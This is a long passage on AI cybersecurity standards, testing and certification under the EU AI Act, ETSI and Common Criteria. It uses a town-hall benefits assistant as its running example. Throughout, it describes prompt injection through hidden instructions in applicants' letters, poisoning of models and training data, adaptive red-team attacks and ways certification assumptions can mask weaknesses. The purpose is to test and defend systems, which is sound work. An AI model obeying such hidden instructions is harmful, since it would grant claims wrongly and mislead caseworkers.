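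CEN-CENELEC's draft sets out a sequence of analyses for the vendor. The vendor first describes the circumstances in which the AI system operates and the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI, threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. A risk combines the probability of an incident with the damage it would do. For the benefits assistant, a relevant circumstance is that it reads letters from strangers. The vulnerability is that its language model does not separate instructions from data, and the threat is an applicant who hides an instruction in a letter. The risk is that the town hall grants claims it should have refused.

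After deciding which risks matter, the vendor chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. The draft divides the measures against each of the Act's five types of attack into five kinds: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Against data poisoning, the vendor of the benefits assistant might combine these measures:

| Kind of measure | Possible measure against doctored case files |
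|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept files only from named officials and record where each file came from |
| Detect | Look for odd patterns, such as a landlord whose tenants always receive grants |
| Respond | Suspend the assistant's recommendations while someone investigates |
| Resolve | Remove the doctored files and train the model again from a clean version |
| Control | Send unusually large awards to a second caseworker |

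"Control" here means a measure that limits an attack's consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. Most security texts use the word more broadly. For example, the second caseworker in the table is a control in this narrower sense, because they would catch some wrong awards even if nobody had yet noticed the poisoning.

Prompt injection does not fit this scheme well because the Act's list does not name it. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a separate clause on generative AI. But that clause is about one page long, compared with about two pages each for data poisoning and model poisoning, and has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. A short clause can still be strict, but this one may be the most important part of the standard for a product built on a language model.

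The introduction to the draft states, "It is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks." If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use alternative measures as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation.

This flexibility is hard to avoid. No provider could meet a requirement for complete protection against prompt injection, and a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. But the provider writes its own justification and has a financial interest in concluding that an expensive technique is unattainable. The exception is safe only if someone independent of the provider reads the justification and has the authority to reject it.

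### The missed deadlines and the postponed rules

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. They submitted the draft standard prEN 18282 to public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and stakeholders can comment, on 7 May 2026. The German enquiry on the draft closed on 15 July.

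Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the draft as under development in July. It was still unfinished in October, according to the European Parliament. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but the earlier delays are a reason not to plan around that date.

EU lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on essential benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

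CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Normally, a formal vote follows a successful enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip this vote, in what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, and that comments from the enquiry would be left for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a reviewer who found the clause on generative AI too thin might have to wait for the second edition to see it improved.

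The shorter procedure may bring the standard out in time for vendors to use it, but it leaves less opportunity to correct a text that will influence how authorities interpret the law. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

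### Why EN 304 223 gives no legal presumption

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows it, authorities assume that the company's product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, states that this legal presumption depends on publication in the Official Journal.

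EN 304 223 is called a "European Standard" because of how ETSI and its national members adopted it, and the title gives it no effect under the AI Act. The text came from a British code, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on high-risk AI. The Commission has not cited EN 304 223 under the Act. ETSI's text uses the Act to explain the roles of Developers and System Operators, but it has no table linking its provisions to the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex that does this.

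By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, had obtained this status under the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to organise and check its work. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. Portail Qualité had listed the standard as published in July, so citation took roughly three months or more. If prEN 18282 came out in January 2027 and its citation took as long, vendors would have less than eight months to apply it before the rules on benefits software take effect.

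A vendor that met both EN 304 223 and EN 18286 would therefore still have to show separately that its assistant complies with Article 15(5). The inventory, permission list and test results produced for EN 304 223 would be useful evidence for a market surveillance authority, although the authority would not have to presume compliance from them. EN 304 223 also covers ordinary security measures, such as a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, that CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves to other standards.

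### American, Malaysian and Saudi texts

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. Each outcome describes a result, such as access permissions being managed and reviewed, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. In August 2025 NIST also proposed a set of more specific control overlays. These take NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies already have to use, and adapt it to particular cases such as a generative assistant, a predictive model or an AI agent.

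A town hall using the Profile would ask whether anyone reviews the assistant's permissions. With an overlay, it would apply the catalogue's least-privilege control to each of the assistant's tools, so that each tool gets only the access it needs. Security staff who know the catalogue can add AI to their usual checks. A small vendor with no experience of federal security rules would probably find it easier to start with ETSI's 72 provisions.

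Malaysia and Saudi Arabia rely on texts from their national agencies. NACSA's framework in Malaysia covers more than AI-specific attacks, so a flaw in a system's upload page is less likely to be missed by two separate standards. Saudi Arabia's draft guidelines share headings with the country's general cybersecurity controls. An agency that writes its own text can revise it quickly when attacks change, but foreign vendors then have another set of requirements to compare with those they already follow.

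### Choosing between fixed and risk-based rules, and between voluntary and binding ones

A fixed baseline gives every vendor the same list of requirements. A town hall can attach it to a call for tenders and compare the answers, and a small company doesn't need a risk analyst to understand it. But the same list applies to a chatbot that gives library opening hours and to an assistant that reads doctors' notes. It can also miss attacks discovered after the committee wrote it.

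Risk-based rules adapt to the product, but they depend on the vendor's own estimate of the risk. Two vendors with nearly identical assistants could reach different conclusions and document them equally well. ETSI's text has some of this weakness too, because System Operators may consider cost and "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose safeguards. When the operator is a town hall, it sets that tolerance without any say from the people who could be wrongly refused housing support.

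For most public bodies, it makes sense to combine a baseline with a risk analysis. Permissions, logs and a contact for vulnerability reports belong in the baseline, because every AI system with access to personal records needs them. A risk analysis is more useful for setting the acceptable number of successful prompt injections, because that number depends on what the assistant can do.

Voluntary texts have so far been completed faster. The British route took about two years from the joint guidelines to an adopted European Standard. The Commission requested standards in May 2023 and had no harmonised cybersecurity standard for AI more than three years later. But this comparison overstates the voluntary route's advantage, because ETSI's text largely leaves open the hardest question, which is how much resistance to attack is enough, and no company risks a fine for failing to meet the standard.

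Binding rules reach vendors that would otherwise do nothing, but they don't apply until December 2027. Until then, buyers can impose some of the same requirements through contracts, and Hall lists procurement and supplier requirements among the uses of EN 304 223. One town hall has little power over a large model developer, but a government that wrote the same requirements into all its purchases would have much more.

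### Requirements that nobody can check, and requirements that cover only paperwork

Only some of the provisions in EN 304 223 are as clear and testable as Hall describes. Anyone can check whether a vendor has published "a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". But the standard also requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No known system withstands every attack, and the provision doesn't specify how strong an attacker to test against or what counts as a pass. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity.

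An agency can find ambiguous requirements before it publishes them by giving two testers the same text and the same AI system. If both follow the text but one passes the system and the other fails it, the wording should be clarified. Without this test, the ambiguity tends to show up later, when vendors look for the most lenient laboratory.

Other requirements are easy to check but reveal little about security. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, which turns the article into yes-or-no questions, includes a check on whether the company has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A vendor could truthfully answer yes even if the report showed that its product had failed. Investigators need such records after an attack, but a requirement to write a report should also specify the result the report must show.

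A simple way to detect this fault is to imagine that the vendor has switched off a safeguard. If no answer on the checklist would change, the checklist covers only paperwork.

### Three requirements for the benefits assistant

The town hall wants to put EN 304 223 into its contract with the vendor. It starts with three of the provisions and rewrites each as a statement that a tester could show is false. The town hall chose the numbers in these statements itself because ETSI's text sets none.

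| Provision | Checkable statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only as required | While handling an application, the assistant can read only that applicant's record and can write only a recommendation. The database refuses and logs everything else. | The live permission list; attempts to open another resident's record and to change bank details |
| New evaluation of released models | Before a new text-recognition model goes live, the vendor compares its hash with the published one and runs the model on 500 payslips with known amounts. It reads at least 495 correctly. | The two hashes; dated results; a sample that the town hall can run again |
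| Resistance to attack | In 200 pairs of letters that differ only by a hidden instruction, the recommendation changes in no more than four pairs. The caseworker's screen shows the hidden text every time. | Results from testers who did not build the assistant; saved images of the screen |

The contract should divide responsibility for the permission statement between the vendor and the town hall. The vendor builds the tools, but the town hall creates the database account they use. If that account can open every resident's file, the assistant will fail the check even if the vendor's software works as agreed. The vendor should therefore be responsible for limiting each tool, and the town hall for limiting the account.

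For the text-recognition model, a matching hash proves only that the vendor has the file the model's developer published. The developer, or somebody with access to the developer's computers, could have tampered with the file before publication. The payslip test catches a model that reads badly in general, but it would probably miss one that misreads only letters with a particular mark, so the town hall should not treat this statement as proof that nobody has poisoned the model. If the public library provides no hash, the vendor has to document why it uses the model anyway, assess the risk and add other safeguards.

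The limit of four pairs in 200 is the hardest number to defend. Even if the assistant passed a test with a limit of zero, the next hidden instruction could still succeed, because an attacker can keep rewording a letter until one version works. The statement therefore also requires the screen to show the hidden text, which gives the caseworker a chance to notice the attack. The town hall can defend a limit of four only as long as a caseworker reads each letter and can reverse a wrong recommendation. If it later allowed the assistant to pay claims automatically, it would have to set a new limit first.

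## Testing a system against the requirements

Once the requirements are written, an evaluator has to check whether a particular AI system meets them. The evaluator may work for an outside laboratory, the vendor or the buyer. Under ETSI EN 304 223, the Developer has to test an AI system before releasing it, and the System Operator has to test it again before deployment, with the Developer's support. The town hall therefore can't meet the standard just by filing the vendor's test report. ETSI only recommends that Developers share their findings, so the town hall may not receive that report unless the contract requires it.

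### From the documents to a verdict

The evaluator first decides what to examine. A CEN-CENELEC technical report on conformity assessment for AI covers products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people. A good result for one of these proves little about another, since a vendor with exemplary procedures can still sell a weak assistant. For the benefits assistant, the evaluator records the version of each model, the system prompt, the permissions and the surrounding software. If the vendor later rewrites the system prompt, the test results apply to a version that the town hall no longer uses.

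Acceptance criteria are the results that count as a pass. The evaluator, the vendor and the town hall should agree on them before anyone runs a test. The town hall's contract allows hidden instructions to change the recommendation in at most four of 200 pairs of letters. If the test finds six changes and nobody has defined what counts as a changed recommendation, the vendor can argue that two of them were harmless because they only moved from "refuse" to "ask for more evidence", and the assistant passes.

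The evaluator then collects evidence, starting with the easiest to obtain. For the requirement that the assistant can read only the record of the applicant whose case it is handling, the vendor's design documents should describe this limit and how the software enforces it. Reading them can quickly expose gaps, such as a tool that is in the software but that the documents don't mention. However, documents mostly show what the vendor intended to build.

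Interviews bring out what people actually do. An engineer might mention an undocumented support account that can open every record. A caseworker might admit to approving most recommendations without opening the letters. Since people may also describe what they think they should do, it helps to ask them to demonstrate the task on their own screen.

Next, the evaluator inspects the configuration, in this case by reading the live list of permissions in the town hall's database. This has to be the installation that handles real applications, because a vendor's demonstration copy may have stricter settings. The evaluator then makes the assistant try to open another resident's record and checks that the database blocks and logs the attempt. This test can catch problems that are hard to see in a list, such as two individually harmless permissions that together give access to everything.

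For each requirement, the verdict should be "met", "not met" or "not established". Nobody outside the company that developed the language model can examine its original training data, so the evaluator can't establish that the data is free of poisoning. The verdict on that requirement should be "not established", because a pass would treat missing evidence as evidence that the data is clean.

### A full assessment with a published catalogue

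The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire for assessing an AI system on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used it to assess a model that recognises emotions in faces. The model is part of an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's expression.

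Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt its model and assessed the copy. It sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and got 53.88% of the validation images right, but its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four emotions would have a confidence of 25%. The entropy of its answers, which measures how even that spread is, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The model therefore gave its chosen answers only slightly more probability than the alternatives.

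The training data also lacked information about people's age, race and gender, so the researchers could not check whether the model worked equally well for everyone. They added a third set of images, labelled all the images by demographic group, built a larger model and repeated the assessment.

| Measurement | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% (validation images) | 68.19% (test images) |
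| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | No data | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | No data | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | No data | 45.61% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 54.89% |

The improved model exceeded the 60% minimum for accuracy, and the researchers concluded that it satisfied the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, though they acknowledge that they were assessing their own work. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. The model's confidence also rose, but if the 78.7% figure is an average over all the test images, the model is about ten points more confident than its accuracy justifies.

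The system passed despite its weak result for older people because the researchers could not find more training images for this group and because older people were not the installation's main audience. The researchers note that other uses would require fixing this weakness before certification. For example, a town hall that receives applications from pensioners could not accept a similar gap in its software.

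Autischer and colleagues found two main gaps between their assessment and compliance with the AI Act. No harmonised standards were available to give the system a legal presumption of conformity, and the catalogue can't replace the Act's formal conformity assessment, which ends with an EU declaration of conformity. The provider of such a system would also need a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. It would have to check that the intended use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes. The standards gap has narrowed only slightly since the study. The standard whose citation Ingenieros.es reported in October covers quality management and doesn't include methods for testing a model.

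The study examined only reliability and fairness, partly because time was short, and left out the catalogue's security dimension. A system could therefore achieve the same good results again and still follow an instruction hidden in a letter.

### The security tests in the European draft

Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 covers security testing in about three pages. It has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial, confidentiality and model exploitation testing, and for composite and red-team testing, which combines several attacks.

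Poisoning resistance testing measures whether doctored training data would get past the vendor's checks and how much harm it would do. For the benefits assistant, a tester could add fake cases to a copy of the old case files and count how many the checks catch. The tester could then train a model on that copy and see whether its recommendations shift in favour of a particular landlord's tenants.

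This is much harder when someone else trained the model, as with the assistant's text-recognition model. Random samples help little. If a tampered model misreads only letters with a mark that appears on one in 10,000, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one. The tester has to search for such triggers deliberately and may still miss them.

In adversarial testing, testers alter inputs as an attacker would. They might alter scanned payslips, then compare the amounts the assistant extracts with the amounts a person reads.

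Prompt injection has no heading of its own in clause 11. It seems to fit best under adversarial testing, because the draft defines model evasion broadly as an attack that alters an AI system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The town hall should still make sure the test plan lists prompt injection by name. Otherwise a laboratory could accurately report that it had completed adversarial testing when it had tested altered payslips but no hidden instructions.

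Confidentiality testing checks whether an outsider could extract secrets. Under the draft, these include the training data, the model's parameters and the system prompt. Before the vendor fine-tunes the model, a tester can add invented case files to the training data, each with a unique name and diagnosis, and later try to make the assistant repeat them. If the assistant reveals an invented diagnosis, it could also reveal a real one. A tester can also check whether someone could tell from the assistant's answers that a particular person's file was in the training data, which would reveal that the person once applied for benefits.

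Model exploitation testing looks for flaws already present in a model's design, configuration or implementation. For example, the assistant's settings might let it file a second recommendation that overwrites the first without leaving a record. A tester can also load the downloaded text-recognition model on an isolated computer and check whether any hidden code runs.

In red-team testing, the testers act as attackers who are given a goal, such as getting a false claim approved, and choose how to reach it. They might combine two attacks that the assistant resisted separately, such as an altered payslip and a hidden instruction not to compare it with the applicant's record. With the manager's permission, a red team can also test the caseworkers by slipping manipulated letters into their normal caseload and counting how many they notice. This gives the town hall evidence of whether the caseworkers'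 review works as a safeguard.

All these tests measure how well the assistant resists attack, whereas separate tests measure a frontier model's ability to hack other systems. The upload page also needs an ordinary security test.

The draft's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. But its subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for pass marks suited to every kind of high-risk AI system. Vendors and buyers will probably still have to agree on many of the pass marks themselves.

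### How much the tester may know

The draft has a separate subclause on what testers should assume an attacker knows. In a black-box test, the testers know only what an outsider could find out. In a white-box test, they can see everything, including the source code and the model's weights. In a grey-box test, they can see some of this information, such as the system prompt and the logs.

An attacker may know more about the benefits assistant than a black-box test assumes. An applicant can only send in letters and wait for a decision, but the vendor sells the same product to many town halls, and a former caseworker could describe how it behaves. The text-recognition model comes from a public library, so an attacker can download it, study its weights and practise on it for months. A white-box test is therefore the realistic choice for this part of the assistant. Such a test is normally impossible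 for the language model, because the model developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where neither the vendor nor the tester can see them.

Extra knowledge also compensates for lack of time, since a tester may have ten days while an attacker can take a year. If the logs show that the assistant ignored a hidden instruction because the text-recognition model had misread it, the tester can correct the letter and try again instead of wrongly concluding that the assistant resisted the attack.

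Vendors have reason to object, because they may have to reveal trade secrets and because an attack that works only with full knowledge of the software can make the product look weaker than it is in ordinary use. The town hall can give testers more access than a likely attacker would have, and address the second objection by asking them to record what knowledge each successful attack required. A weakness that any applicant could exploit is more urgent than one that requires the source code.

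### ETSI's test method

ETSI's EN 304 223 leaves the testing method to a separate document, TS 104 216, which it describes as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. TS 104 216 is an informative reference, so a company can conform to the standard without using it.

ETSI adopted the standard EN 304 223 in December 2025, but its test method, TS 104 216, was still in development the following month, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) from techUK, a British trade association for technology companies. Without a common method, each laboratory has to design its own tests for provisions such as resistance to adversarial attacks.

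Two other ETSI technical reports offer some help with testing. One is *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024). The other is TR 103 910, which Fraunhofer FOKUS helped write and describes in *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. TR 103 910 provides measures of correctness, robustness, bias and security, and recommends methods such as risk-based testing, which puts the most effort where failure would do the most harm. For the benefits assistant, that would mean testing more for wrongly refused claims than for badly formatted letters.

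The similarly numbered TS 104 008 has a different purpose. ETSI (2026) presents it as a method for automated, ongoing assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

If testers send the benefits assistant 300 letters with hidden instructions and none changes a recommendation, the success rate in the test is zero. The true rate, meaning the share of all such letters that would work, could still be higher, because the testers may by chance have tried only letters that fail.

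Call the true rate *p*. A single letter fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest true rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300 × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 1%. The same steps work for any number of attempts *n*, which gives the rule of three: if all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a success.

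The town hall will receive more than one letter, so the overall risk is higher than the 1% rate for a single letter. If 50 applicants send hostile letters and each letter has a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.605 = 0.395, or about 40%.

The table gives the corresponding figures for other test results. The last column uses the highest plausible rate, so it shows a bad case rather than a forecast.

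| Successful attacks in the test | Highest plausible true rate | Chance that at least one of 50 hostile letters succeeds (to the nearest 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 5% | 90% |
| 0 of 200 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 0 of 300 | 1% | 40% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 4 of 200 | 4.5% | 90% |

The last row is the worst result that the town hall's contract allows. The calculation works the same way, but adds up the probabilities of zero to four successes. An assistant that only just passes could have a true rate of 4.5%, and at least one of the 50 hostile letters would then almost certainly get through. The limit can also be unfair to the vendor, because an assistant with a true rate of 1% would fail the test about one time in 20 by chance.

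More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, but the number of distinct approaches matters as much as the number of letters. If 300 letters are rewordings of one trick, they may all fail for the same reason, and testers would learn little about other tricks. Software can easily send thousands of letters, but somebody has to make sure that they use different approaches.

### Attackers who learn from failure

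Real attackers learn from each failure, change the letter and try again, so their attempts aren't independent. Once a letter works, they can reuse it or pass it on. If 50 applicants copy that letter, most of the copies may succeed, even though only one letter in 100 worked in the test.

Attackers also choose how many times to try. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts and has a 1% chance of success each time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The town hall would probably notice 300 letters from the same applicant, but it would not notice an attacker who practised on a similar assistant built with the same language model and sent only the letter that worked.

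In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The original tests had badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do, although these were skilled researchers with time to experiment, and few housing applicants would go to such lengths. The assistant's evaluator should therefore run a second kind of test, in which an experienced tester has a fixed number of days to get a false claim recommended and may change approach at any time. The useful results are the time to the first success and how often the same letter works again. The rule of three does not apply to this test,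 because each attempt builds on the earlier ones.

### Reading a test report

A buyer who can't repeat the tests has to judge them from the report. The omissions in the right-hand column are reasons to ask the laboratory for more information before relying on its verdict.

| What a good report states | Omission or wording that suggests a weak one |
|---|---|
| Versions of the models, system prompt and permissions | "The latest version", or no mention of which installation the testers used |
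| Who did the testing, who paid and who built the product | No names, or no statement about independence |
| Acceptance criteria and the date of agreement | Criteria that first appear next to the results |
| Number of attempts and successes for each type of attack | A percentage alone, or "no critical issues" |
| What the testers knew and how many days they had | Only "comprehensive testing" |
| Attacks left out, with reasons | No mention of prompt injection for a product that reads outsiders' letters |
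| Results of new tests after each repair | A list of problems that the vendor says it has fixed |

The number of attempts is especially easy to leave out. "The assistant blocked 99% of attacks" could mean that one attack in 100 succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate for attacks of almost 5%. If 100 in 10,000 succeeded, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. A report of no successful attacks needs closer scrutiny, because language models have no complete defence against prompt injection. The testers may have had too little time or tried only well-known attacks.

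In the invented example, an outside laboratory checks the three statements in the town hall's contract and reports these results:

| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to the current applicant's record | The database refused and logged all 80 forbidden actions. The live permission list matched the contract. | Met |
| New evaluation of the text-recognition model | The hashes matched. The model read 497 of 500 payslips correctly. | Met |
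| Resistance to hidden instructions | The recommendation changed in three of 200 pairs. The caseworker's screen failed to show the hidden text in five letters. | Not met |

Eighty attempts are enough for the permission check because the database applies a fixed rule, which gives the same answer each time unless someone changes the settings. Only three recommendations changed, but the assistant still fails the third requirement because the contract also requires the screen to show the hidden text every time.

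The laboratory also gave one tester two days to attack the assistant freely. By the second afternoon, the tester had written a letter that produced a favourable recommendation in 18 of 20 attempts. The contract set no limit for this kind of test, so the laboratory reports the result without a verdict. The town hall postpones the launch until the vendor has repaired the screen. It then has the laboratory repeat all 200 pairs, because a repair that reveals the text in those five letters could hide it in others. It also asks the laboratory to show the tester's successful letter to caseworkers who don't know about the test, to see whether they would stop the claim.

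## Issuing a certificate

Before relying on a certificate, a buyer has to find out what the certification body examined. It may have been a person's knowledge, a company's procedures or an actual piece of software. Suppose the vendor of the benefits assistant lists five certificates in its sales brochure:

| What was certified | Scheme | What the vendor's certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | CSPAI, India | One of the vendor's engineers |
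| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001, international | The vendor's procedures for managing AI |
| Organisation | Cyber Trust mark, Singapore | The vendor's own security, including its use of AI |
| Service | AIC4, Germany | The cloud service that runs the language model |
| Product | EUCC, European Union | A security chip in the vendor's servers |

Even if all five documents are genuine, the assistant could still follow an instruction hidden in a landlord's letter. The AIC4 document is, strictly speaking, an attestation report, but vendors tend to advertise it alongside certificates.

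### Certificates for people and organisations

India's Certified Security Professional for Artificial Intelligence (CSPAI) is a certificate for individuals. Tech Observer's *CERT-In and SISA launch ANAB-accredited AI security certification program* describes it as a joint programme of CERT-In, the national incident response team, and SISA, a private security company. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited it. Trained staff are useful to both buyers and suppliers, since a town hall where nobody understands prompt injection will struggle to read a test report. But a manager can overrule a certified engineer, and the engineer can leave the company. The launch report does not give the number of certificate holders.

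ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Auditors check whether the organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and corrects faults. They don't have to attack any of its AI systems, so the certificate does not establish that any system is secure. The vendor's assistant could fail every test and the vendor could keep the certificate, provided it recorded the failures and followed its own procedure for dealing with them.

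Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Many private certification bodies issue these certificates, and ISO issues none, so a reliable total is hard to find. Buyers should check the scope printed on the certificate, because a large company can have one department certified and advertise the result under the company's name. Unlike EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

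Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced its Cyber Trust mark in 2022. Independent certification bodies assess an organisation's security measures and place it on one of five levels, depending on the risks it faces. In April 2025 the agency extended the mark to cover AI, cloud services and the computers that control machinery. A Cyber Trust mark would give the town hall some reason to expect that the vendor keeps the old case files secure. It would be weak evidence that the assistant is secure, because the mark covers how an organisation protects itself, not how well its products resist attack. The number of marks issued would not measure how widely the AI provisions are used, since organisations that barely use AI can hold the same mark.

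### Attestation reports on a cloud service

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published its AI cloud criteria catalogue, AIC4, in February 2021. It applies to cloud-based AI services and builds on C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. An auditor, usually from an accounting firm, examines the provider's controls and writes an attestation report. The BSI does not issue these reports, so there is no register of certificates.

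Auditors write two types of report. Type 1 covers whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. Type 2 also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose the developer of the language model claims that it tests each new version for robustness before release. For a type 1 report, the auditor checks that this procedure exists. For type 2, the auditor picks some of the year's releases and asks for the test results. Unlike a certificate, which usually states only that the requirements were met, the type 2 report would list two untested releases out of 20 as a deviation, and a customer could ask what happened.

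Customers have to read the whole report to get this benefit, and providers often release it only under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor tests the provider's controls, not the model. The catalogue has criteria on security and robustness, but it predates the term "prompt injection", which came into use in 2022. A report on the language model's cloud service leaves out everything the vendor added to the model, including fine-tuning, the system prompt and tools.

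### How a product gets an EU certificate

The European Union's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC) certifies products using Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of hardware and software that 17 EU countries already used under an older agreement. The scheme is voluntary, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*. It went live on 27 February 2025, according to *Introducing EUCC* by Thales, a French manufacturer that holds a certificate itself.

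A certificate from August 2025 illustrates the steps. It covers an NXP Semiconductors secure element (a chip that protects secret keys), together with its operating system and an embedded SIM function.

NXP first had to write a security target, a document that defines the product's boundaries, the threats it should withstand and the functions that protect it. The scheme's regulation, reproduced on the website Glama, lets an applicant define the security target itself or base it on a certified protection profile, a common set of requirements for one kind of product, such as a smart card. A profile makes competing products easier to compare. Without one, an applicant can leave the weakest part of its product outside the boundaries.

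The laboratory and the certification body both need accreditation, and ENISA publishes documents on the scheme's requirements for each. A national authority must also authorise both bodies for certificates at the higher of the scheme's two assurance levels. The authority either issues the certificate itself or allows a private body to do so. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the scheme's first two certificates about six weeks after the launch.

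NXP's laboratory was SGS Brightsight. The certification body, TrustCB, issued the certificate on 19 August 2025 at assurance level "high", according to its list *EUCC Certificates* (2025). The list also gives several codes for the certificate, of which AVA_VAN.5 matters most to a buyer. AVA_VAN is the part of Common Criteria in which the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. Of its five levels, 1 and 2 correspond to the EU level "substantial", and 3 to 5 correspond to "high".

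The laboratory scores each attack it finds by adding up points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access to the product that the attack requires. An attack that takes a layman an afternoon scores close to zero, and one that needs several experts, secret design documents and six months scores more than 30. Under the general method, a product passes at levels 1 and 2 if it has no exploitable weakness that scores below 10 in its intended environment. The thresholds are 14 for level 3, 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. Smart cards and similar chips have their own scoring rules, with a threshold of 31 for level 5. This means the laboratory found no practical attack on NXP's chip that scores below 31.

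Finally, ENISA publishes the certificate, the certification report and the security target. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 74 certificates in August 2026, about four a month since the launch. The two dozen oldest are mostly for chips and smart cards, with a few for routers, switches and similar products, and none is for an AI system. One is for a series of Huawei routers, although EU officials want to remove Huawei's equipment from critical networks. The certificate does not conflict with that aim, because a laboratory examines whether a product resists attack and cannot determine whether a government could put pressure on its maker.

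### What would have to change to certify a language model

In the tests described earlier, one tester needed less than two days to write a letter that produced a favourable recommendation in 18 of 20 attempts. Under the general Common Criteria method, that attack would score roughly as follows:

| Factor | The tester's letter | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a day, less than a week | 1 |
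| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information only | 0 |
| Access | Easy, since anyone can send in a letter | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

With 5 points, the assistant would fail even at the lowest level. It would still fail if the tester counted as an expert, which would raise the total to 8. Most language model products that read text from strangers would probably do no better.

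The vendor can get around this problem by including assumptions about the product's surroundings in the security target. The laboratory does not test whether customers fulfil these assumptions. If the vendor wrote "a caseworker reads every letter and can reverse every recommendation", the laboratory might accept that the attack can't succeed in the intended environment. The certificate would then be correct only for town halls whose caseworkers read the letters. A buyer should therefore read the assumptions in a security target before checking the assurance level.

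A scheme would have to accept claims about how often attacks succeed in order to certify the model honestly. A Common Criteria evaluation ends with a statement that the product has no exploitable weakness up to a certain level of effort. A defensible claim for a language model would be that a tester with ten days and access to the system prompt succeeded in fewer than a stated share of attempts. The scheme would have to set that share for each use, as the town hall did in its contract.

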